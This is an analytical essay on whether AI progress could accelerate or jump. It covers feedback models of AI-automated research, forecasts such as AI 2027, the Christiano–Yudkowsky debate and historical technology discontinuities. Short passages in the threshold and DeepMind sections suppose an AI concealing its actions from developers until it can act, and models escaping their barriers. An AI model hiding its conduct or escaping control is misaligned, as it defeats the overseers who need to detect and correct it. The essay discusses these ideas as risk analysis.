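The speed of take-off depends heavily on the gap between the thresholds. If, again for illustration, effective compute grew tenfold a year without feedback, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a 100-fold gap would take two. With no gap, AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in one step. The model can therefore represent a jump, but only if its user sets the gap to nearly zero, and there is little evidence about how large the gap should be.

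Davidson's later work at Forethought, a research organisation, focuses on the software loop and holds compute fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. Their main inputs were the initial speed-up from automation, the value of *r*, and how far current software is from the best possible. They thought a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

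Their range for *r* ran from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If the first doubling takes four months, the simple equation reaches infinity after about three years when *r* is 1.2 and after about ten months when it is 3.6. When *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last. Because the range includes both an explosion and a fizzle, the resulting probabilities mostly reflect how likely the modellers thought different input values were.

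### The take-off forecast behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project measures the feedback with the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, the ratio of the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help to its speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take. In the scenario, it is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

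These multipliers are lower than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. Once the scenario's leading company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, it can use 6% of its compute to run about 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland still put the multiplier at only 4, so their forecast already assumes that bottlenecks waste most of this extra labour. They also point out that algorithms have supplied only about half of past progress, with more compute supplying the rest. Quadrupling the pace of algorithmic progress therefore multiplies the overall pace by about 2.5.

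The take-off forecast turns multipliers into dates by splitting the path to superintelligence into stages between milestones. For each stage, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need on their own, then divide by the multiplier, which rises along the way. For example, if a stage would take human researchers ten years and the multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 25 during it, the stage would take about one year. With multipliers half as large, it would take about two.

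Both inputs are largely matters of judgement, as the forecasters acknowledge, because nobody has watched people do this research or measured a multiplier of 25. Up to the end of 2026, the forecasters relied heavily on straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027 they adjusted the trends upwards to allow for feedback. They estimated that it would take a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses people at everything, but warned that it could happen up to five times faster or slower, which means anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Sarma and colleagues complain that influential take-off models have had no independent validation, which is a fair criticism of a forecast this sensitive to a few judgements. They recommend the kind of adversarial testing that climate and economic models receive.

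### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and limits

A machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the equation, when *r* = 0.5, progress slows even if AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point more generally, and note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

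Believers in a strong loop can accept all this, because an estimate of *r* already includes the average rate at which ideas have become harder to find. A better objection is that AI's contributions may run out sooner than the average suggests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches very quickly and leave the high ones to people, in which case the agent's early gains would be a poor guide to its later ones.

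Something similar can happen between parts of a system. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes *growth spurts* and think uneven automation is likely to cause them. A spurt could look just like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

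The most discussed bottleneck is experiments. AI systems doing research can think faster, but they still have to train models to see whether an idea works. If experiments take up half of research time and AI can't shorten them, instantaneous thinking only doubles the speed of research. If they take up a tenth, research becomes ten times as fast. Experiments also use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

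Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that researchers with better taste choose better experiments and learn more from each. A fixed compute budget would then yield more progress, though it's hard to say how much more. Data could settle the question, but Whitfill and Wu got inconclusive results when they tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or simply asking managers what they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

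A software feedback loop may also need more training compute to keep going. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until developers had enough compute, and a software loop on fixed chips would soon stop. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones. This is plausible, but no one has yet shown that such algorithms exist.

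Physical limits end every explosion eventually, so the disagreement is over how far away they are. In the example with *r* = 2, suppose that software can double only ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level. It would get there in a little over 13 months. If it could double twenty times, to a million times that level, the second ten doublings would take less than two weeks. The distance to the limit therefore hardly affects how long the explosion lasts but largely determines how big it is. (In practice the last doublings would probably slow down as the limit approached.)

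Estimates of that distance are very uncertain. The Forethought simulation based its estimate on one author's interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, which others then reviewed. He conceded in a comment that the uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed, which would make really dramatic explosions more likely. The AI Futures Project gives a more modest example. If AI suddenly made research 100 times faster, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might halve every four days or so, but only five to ten times before it levelled off.

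METR's note reviews many of these bottlenecks and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It therefore concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a prediction that such an acceleration will happen.

### How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies use AI far more in their research than they did a year ago. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its Claude Code tool in early 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 by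 late August.

These figures measure use, which can grow without much benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a measure closer to output. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI makes code easier to write, so people may write more of it for less important purposes. The same report compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant to research taste, although choosing well at a given moment is easier than directing a project.

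Estimates of the overall speed-up vary a lot. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times for Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. There is good reason to distrust such reports. An influential METR experiment in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced software developers down.

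Results are more modest when AI works alone. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had cut the training time by a factor of 33. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain. METR then let six AI models start from an already highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. This was a hard test because the easy improvements had already been found, but mature AI research is full of similar problems.

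### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

A large speed-up does not by itself show that *r* or anything like it exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep getting faster even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

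loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research corresponds to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from the past relationship between compute and ECI scores that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

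The loop sustains itself if the remaining quantity, the gain in research effort from one more ECI point, is at least about 15%. At that rate, 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, which eventually produces another 1% gain in algorithms. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

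To estimate how far off this is, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and perhaps zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. On these numbers, a 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of only 0.56%, so the feedback loop dies out without outside input.

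That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because it depends on the estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1. The table gives the loop strength for both growth rates and for productivity gains of 2 and 4.

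| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Fourfold productivity gain | Twofold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Tenfold a year | 1.18 | 0.59 |

One of the four combinations passes the test, but it needs the most generous value for both inputs. Productivity gains among engineers also overstate gains in research as a whole, because research needs more than labour. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would lower the return. The most likely reading is still that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period. But published estimates differ enough to change the answer, and METR's note describes the calibration as a very loose first draft.

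The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more to research than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This fits the expectation but doesn't confirm it, since coding agents could give research a single large boost, after which it would continue at a steady, higher speed.

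Acceleration can also come from economic feedback. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops, progress can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, and investors, power supplies or local opposition to data centres could interrupt them. Acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check, such as mathematics and algorithm optimisation, while AI improves at ordinary speed in the rest of the economy.

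### Where a jump could enter

In none of these models does the feedback itself produce a jump, because software is a stock that accumulates, like water in a bath. Opening the tap further makes the level rise faster, but the level can't skip heights. A modeller who wants a discontinuity has to add it, and can do so in several places.

Automation might have a threshold. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people no longer hold it back. If a model has the automated share rise smoothly, the pace of research climbs steeply but continuously. If the modeller assumes that one new system takes the share from 90% to 100% overnight, the pace leaps. Even then, the level of software only starts to rise more steeply. This is a trend break, though infrequent tests could make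 it look like a jump.

A sudden rise in investment can change the slope of capability growth or cause a jump, depending on what the money buys. Hiring ten times as many researchers changes the slope. Using ten times as much compute in a single training run can cause a jump, because a model's capability depends directly on the compute used to train it. The jump would be larger if developers already had good algorithms that needed more compute. In an extreme case considered by Cunningham and colleagues, where algorithms are far ahead of the available compute, ten times the compute makes AI a hundred times as capable. The modeller would still have to choose the size and date of the investment.

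The clearest way to get a true jump in software is a new paradigm, a method that does at once what would have taken years of gradual improvement. Existing models mostly smooth out such events. The AI Futures Project, for example, counts the change from game-playing systems to large language models as algorithmic progress, which makes it part of an average annual rate. A modeller could add random jumps to *S*, but would have to choose their frequency and size, since the feedback equation determines neither.

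This also limits what developers can learn by monitoring the feedback loop. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they want AI companies to track it in a standard way. They suggest that if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research, planners who expect AGI late should reconsider. Such monitoring should give some warning of a fast continuous take-off, because the speed-up would grow before progress was fastest, but it would give no warning of a new paradigm that a few people discovered on their own.

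## The arguments over whether AI progress will jump

Feedback alone doesn't produce a jump, so people who expect one need another reason for it, and people who expect no jump need a reason to rule one out. Both sides appeal mainly to how technologies usually develop and to human evolution as evidence about intelligence. The dispute affects how people should prepare. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, people who expect a sudden take-off should concentrate on getting the technical details right before it happens. The slower the take-off, the more it matters whether anyone can steer governments and companies through a series of new technologies.

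### Christiano's case for weaker versions first

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much.
3. Incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

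The argument relies on competition. In a later discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said that valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and that bigger returns attract more people to that work. He added that once many people have searched a field, a small new idea is unlikely to have a big impact. The essay applies the same reasoning to money. If a project can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth it for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world.

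Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden and probably fatal take-off, agreed that technology often takes a lot of work but said the conclusion also requires that AGI cost something like $100 billion, that several investors spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion buy much of the benefit. He thought that 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough to invent something, and that their invention might have no predecessors that could do much of the same work.

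Large language models have so far fit Christiano's premises better. Several companies have spent enormous sums on systems well short of AGI, and customers pay to use them. This supports his view, but not overwhelmingly. If gradual progress made such a boom twice as likely as sudden progress did, someone who started with even odds would now give gradual progress a 67% chance. The boom also doesn't establish that the last step to AGI will resemble the earlier ones.

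### What the doubling test measures

Christiano defines a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and he predicts that this will happen. According to AI Impacts, he also expects output to double over eight years before it doubles in two. These criteria mostly measure how fast AI's economic output grows, rather than whether AI progress jumps.

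*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it was about to become transformative. A reply to the essay offers a simple model of when this would happen. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. For simplicity, suppose also that human output stays constant while AI output grows by a factor of *g* every year. If AI output starts a year at *a* times human output, the total doubles that year when

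1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*)

This gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). The table shows how much the whole economy has grown in the four years before that point.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of the economy over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

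The dividing line is at about threefold annual growth in AI output, as stated in the reply, because a little ordinary growth in human output would raise the economy's four-year growth from 98% to over 100%. When AI output grows tenfold a year, the economy grows by an eighth in four years and then doubles in one, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential. A fast continuous take-off can therefore fail Christiano's test.

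A world in which AI progress jumps can also pass this test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion that begins with his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky imagined a group that uses a language model to persuade voters and politicians to open borders and allow more housing. The new policies double world output over four years, and then someone builds an AGI that ends the world. Christiano would have won the bet, but the earlier doubling would not have made anyone safer.

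World output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one. At 3% growth a year, it takes 23 years to double. This doesn't yet count against either man, because Christiano's fast growth may not have started and Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. But the test could soon become hard for Christiano to pass. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years and then doubles output within a year, there will hardly have been time for a four-year doubling first, even if AI's abilities never jump. Christiano has put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one at about 30%.

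### Thresholds between ability and impact

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he denies that it would have nearly as much impact as the better one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, a reactor that almost did so was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also implies that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10% of Amazon's value.

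He gives several reasons why a small improvement in AI might matter a great deal. A few new ideas can complete a design, as when AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though little in it was new to AI. A small improvement can also cross a threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its developers will wait, but it may act once it can hide everything. Conversely, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if bureaucracy causes most of the delay.

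Feedback also has a threshold. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original number of neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies the original number by about 22,000. Yudkowsky concludes that mediocre self-improvement might precede excellent self-improvement by only a month, or even an hour.

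The arithmetic is right, but the number of neutrons still passes through every intermediate value. Crossing the threshold turns shrinkage into growth, which is a trend break rather than a jump. In AI research, the corresponding threshold is the point at which the loop sustains itself, and most of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates fell below it. People can watch for this threshold, though current estimates are too rough to show how close it is. Concealment is harder to watch for, because an AI that was biding its time would look much like a harmless one.

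AI's impact has grown gradually in AI research, where it is easiest to see. AI that does part of the research has sped it up somewhat, and METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which is not a leap to superintelligence. This evidence favours Christiano's view, but it can't show what will happen at thresholds AI hasn't reached.

### Chimpanzees, humans and bookshops

Yudkowsky's most important evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It favoured brains that could chip stone axes and outwit rivals, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear plants. He concludes that some small changes to a brain must make it far more general, and that AI developers might come across one.

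Christiano answers that evolution did not select for usefulness. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly in AI.

Christiano adds that this example can support the rival view, that intelligence is inherently jumpy, only up to a limit. Let *p* be the probability of seeing such a gap between chimpanzees and humans even if deliberate work on intelligence would progress smoothly. By Bayes' rule, seeing the gap can multiply the odds of the rival view by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one third, someone who gave that view 10% before considering the gap should raise it to at most 25%. Yudkowsky replies that theories that explain away the few contradictory cases often have low prior probabilities. If *p* is one twentieth, the same person could raise the 10% to as much as 69%.

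Nobody knows how to estimate *p*, so the formula only shows where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. Christiano's explanation has some merit, since selection clearly didn't reward early humans for nuclear physics. It explains why evolution might have taken so long to reach general intelligence, but Yudkowsky is right that we still need to explain why such a small change produced so much of it.

In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, an ally of Yudkowsky, argued that the record of technology in general is nearly irrelevant, because physics doesn't depend on what people consider impactful. He compared this to a customer in a bookshop, who shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so Bensinger would reason from brains rather than from steam engines or telescopes.

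Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, preferred to start from a base rate for such jumps (about 5%, for illustration) and depart from it only for a specific reason. Entirely new physics would have been such a reason for nuclear bombs. He saw no similar reason for AI, because he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

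Their disagreement therefore comes down to whether AGI will be today's AI on a larger scale. Shah's starting point will look sound if larger versions of existing systems come to handle unfamiliar problems across many fields, and Bensinger's will if they stall until someone finds a missing ingredient. The evidence up to late 2026 favours Shah's, because models have taken on much longer tasks without a single obvious breakthrough. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, so an ingredient may still be missing.

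### DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes that capabilities rise fairly smoothly with inputs such as compute and research effort, though not necessarily with time. It calls this the *approximate continuity assumption*. If it is true, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next, rather than needing methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. It can improve its detection of misuse as models get better at cyberattacks, and strengthen the barriers around them before they can escape.

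The plan can handle sudden gains in ability if they don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success on a task, are rare enough to address with reasonable resources, and each affect only a narrow ability. For example, a model that suddenly excelled at one part of a cyberattack would still have to carry out the rest.

Part of DeepMind's case is a statistical version of Christiano's point about competition. Thousands of researchers divide AI into many smaller problems. If overall capability were the average of 20 equally important parts, doubling performance on one would raise it by only 5%. If the parts depend on each other, the unsolved ones limit overall capability. The argument is persuasive if the problems are separate, but Yudkowsky largely disputes that premise, because he claims that one change in human evolution improved many abilities at once.

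The measurements in the paper are better evidence:

- Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.
- Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its compute.
- Ruan and colleagues found that the main component of scores on eight benchmarks rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

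An error of 20 points matters, since a forecast of 50% could turn out to be 70%. All three results also concern what happens when developers scale up known methods, so they are weak evidence about unknown ones. DeepMind concedes that a large enough paradigm shift could change the rate of progress, and that it would then have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. It also mentions a less dramatic danger, that someone outside the company might discover a much better way to use a model already on sale, which would suddenly give its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

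A broad leap in ability after a modest increase in inputs would refute the assumption. METR's finding about Anthropic does not refute it, because most of the faster progress apparently came from AI's own contribution to research, which the assumption counts as an input. Almost any acceleration is therefore compatible with the assumption, which makes it hard to refute unless someone measures AI's research effort separately.

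It also means the plan could fail even if the assumption is true. DeepMind expects AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety, so that preparation speeds up along with capabilities. If AI is better at improving AI than at making it safe, capabilities could advance faster than the preparations even while staying exactly on trend relative to research effort.

### Byrnes and the next paradigm

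Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, defends a sudden take-off in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a system that rockets from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. In the version that was common a decade or two ago, a small team does this with very little compute, through recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks most safety researchers are wrong to dismiss the idea. His argument has three main premises:

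1. Large language models will not scale to superintelligence.
2. Some other paradigm will.
3. Once the new paradigm does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to become superintelligent.

Byrnes has suggested that the remaining research might take dozens or hundreds of person-years, compared with the millions implied by *AI 2027*. A thousand researchers could do 200 person-years of work in about ten weeks if it divided neatly among them, but a million person-years would take them a thousand years without AI's help. His conclusion thus depends heavily on the amount of research remaining, which nobody can measure for a still-unidentified paradigm. He cites the human brain as proof that a fairly simple learning method can produce general intelligence on modest hardware.

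One reply, based on Christiano's reasoning, is that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones, and in a field as large as AI, people notice and invest before those methods catch up. Language models went through years of weak versions. Developers also have far more compute than a basement team would, so they would probably reach each level of capability first with an expensive, inefficient system. A fast take-off after a change of paradigm is still possible, but these points make a completely unseen one less likely.

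Byrnes also accuses his colleagues of inconsistency. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them readily agree, when asked directly, that important changes in algorithms or training are possible, but answer any other question about the future of AI as if they expect no such change.

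A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher gives a new paradigm before AGI a 35% chance, and thinks a jump has a 40% chance with one and a 5% chance without. The overall chance of a jump is then

0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 5% ≈ 17%

A researcher who forgets about the new paradigm will plan for 5% instead.

The charge partly fits DeepMind, which admits that paradigms can change but openly plans for the current one. Its reasons are that existing investments and skills favour the current paradigm, that continued success would reduce the incentive to fund others, and that no rival shows comparable promise. The charge doesn't fit one researcher who answered Byrnes and gave a small team with little compute about a 3% chance of producing superintelligence in under two weeks. They also gave a roughly 10% chance to a sudden advance, worth at least two years of progress, before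 AI could fully automate AI research, and thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

How soon a new paradigm might come is a separate question. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of a replacement within *x* years is

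*x* / (*t* + *x*)

Language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's systems, are nine years old by the article's count. Under the rule, an equally important advance therefore has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the article dates to sixteen years ago, those periods are sixteen years and about five. The rule doesn't account for how many people are searching for a new paradigm, and it can't show whether that paradigm would start out better or worse than the old one.

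More people seem to be searching for other paradigms. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes prominent sceptics of scaling, including Yann LeCun, who recently left Meta, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Their efforts weaken DeepMind's argument that success within the current paradigm would discourage investment in others. They also make the version of Byrnes's scenario in which the work happens in obscurity somewhat less likely, since famous researchers with billions of dollars attract attention, and Sutskever expects the new age of research to use "big computers". But a company that raises money publicly can still keep its results secret.

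Byrnes is wrong about language models if they eventually automate AI research completely. As of late 2026, they have made it faster but have not fully automated it. If a new paradigm does appear, the important thing to observe will be whether it stays mediocre for years or only for weeks. Steady progress in language models is little evidence about this, so Byrnes can fairly discount it, but people may be unable to test his view until it is too late to prepare.

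### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new AI method changes little by itself. Someone has to turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Safety requirements, regulation and habit slow each step. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them. On this view, even a jump in what AI can do would change the economy only gradually.

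Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He thinks regulation and bureaucracy hold back growth more than technology does. He says governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more houses, and that if building houses is illegal for people, it will be illegal for AI. But he expects the delays to last only until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them, and then he expects abrupt change. He, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect ordinary economic growth for now, so observing it won't show who is right. They disagree about whether an AI could gain great power without waiting for society to adopt it.

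Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied to the essay in 2025, arguing among other things that people are adopting AI unusually fast. A more serious objection is that the feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on wider adoption. An AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, as OpenAI's rapid adoption of AI coding shows. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that heavy use doesn't guarantee large benefits. But their historical examples mostly involve inventors who had to persuade other people to change, which AI companies don't have to do in their own laboratories.

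Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects mostly normal effects with a small risk of extreme ones, and proposes five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern:

- Simple scaling models stop predicting AI's performance in many fields.
- AI systems substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight.
- Harms grow faster than audits and other forms of oversight can contain them.
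- Compute, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, when they need years to adapt.

Only the test of scaling models directly measures whether capability jumps. The other tests concern speed and control, and a fast but continuous take-off could meet all of them. They are more useful for judging the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, which would be hard to defend if hospitals, courts or power companies rebuilt their work around AI within a year or two. World output does not yet show change on that scale. The acceleration inside Anthropic is better evidence for their critics.

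## How often technologies have jumped, and whether AI has

Shah's 5% was a placeholder for the rate at which technologies jump, which might be estimated from history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has measured past jumps in detail, but mostly in technologies it already suspected of jumping. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took a more neutral sample but measured it less carefully. Their results give a rough idea of how common jumps are, though applying that estimate to AI is harder than it looks.

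### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early. The method has five steps:

1. Find a technology that may have jumped, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin.
2. Choose a metric with historical data, such as the weight of cotton ginned per person per day.
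3. Fit the trend up to each data point, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and work out its yearly rate.
4. Divide the gain since the previous data point by that rate, then subtract the years that actually passed.
5. Judge whether the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

The fourth step amounts to

jump in years = (new value − old value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

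Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula is applied to the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and classes those of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump robust if it passes the fifth step.

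The choice of curve in the third step can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

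Some jumps are so large that they are clearly unusual whether the earlier trend is treated as exponential or linear. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If two doublings take a thousand years, the eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000. A linear trend through the same round numbers gives three million years.

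### Ten clear jumps and what caused them

AI Impacts carried out 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A century or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Most of the 88 jumps are departures from trends too noisy or sparse for a departure to mean much. The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, from the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, to a superconductor discovered in 1987.

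Nuclear weapons had several unusual features that may explain their jump. They used a recently discovered source of energy, the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction requires a critical mass of material. Grace also notes that by the time physicists understood such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, so there was no long period in which people knew about the idea and worked on it cheaply.

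In 1919, Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liners. This jump had a much more ordinary cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so all those improvements in speed entered the record at once. Range was again a pass mark, with speed as the score. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners.

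Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, worth about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross the Atlantic. A forecaster who extrapolated only the record for crossing the ocean would have missed the jump, but Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets speed up faster than planes could have predicted it. This is encouraging for forecasters, because a jump on one metric may follow from smooth progress on two others.

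Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists thought that a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates that the second step equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

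Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and a forecaster who expects the old rate to continue after a jump will underestimate progress for years.

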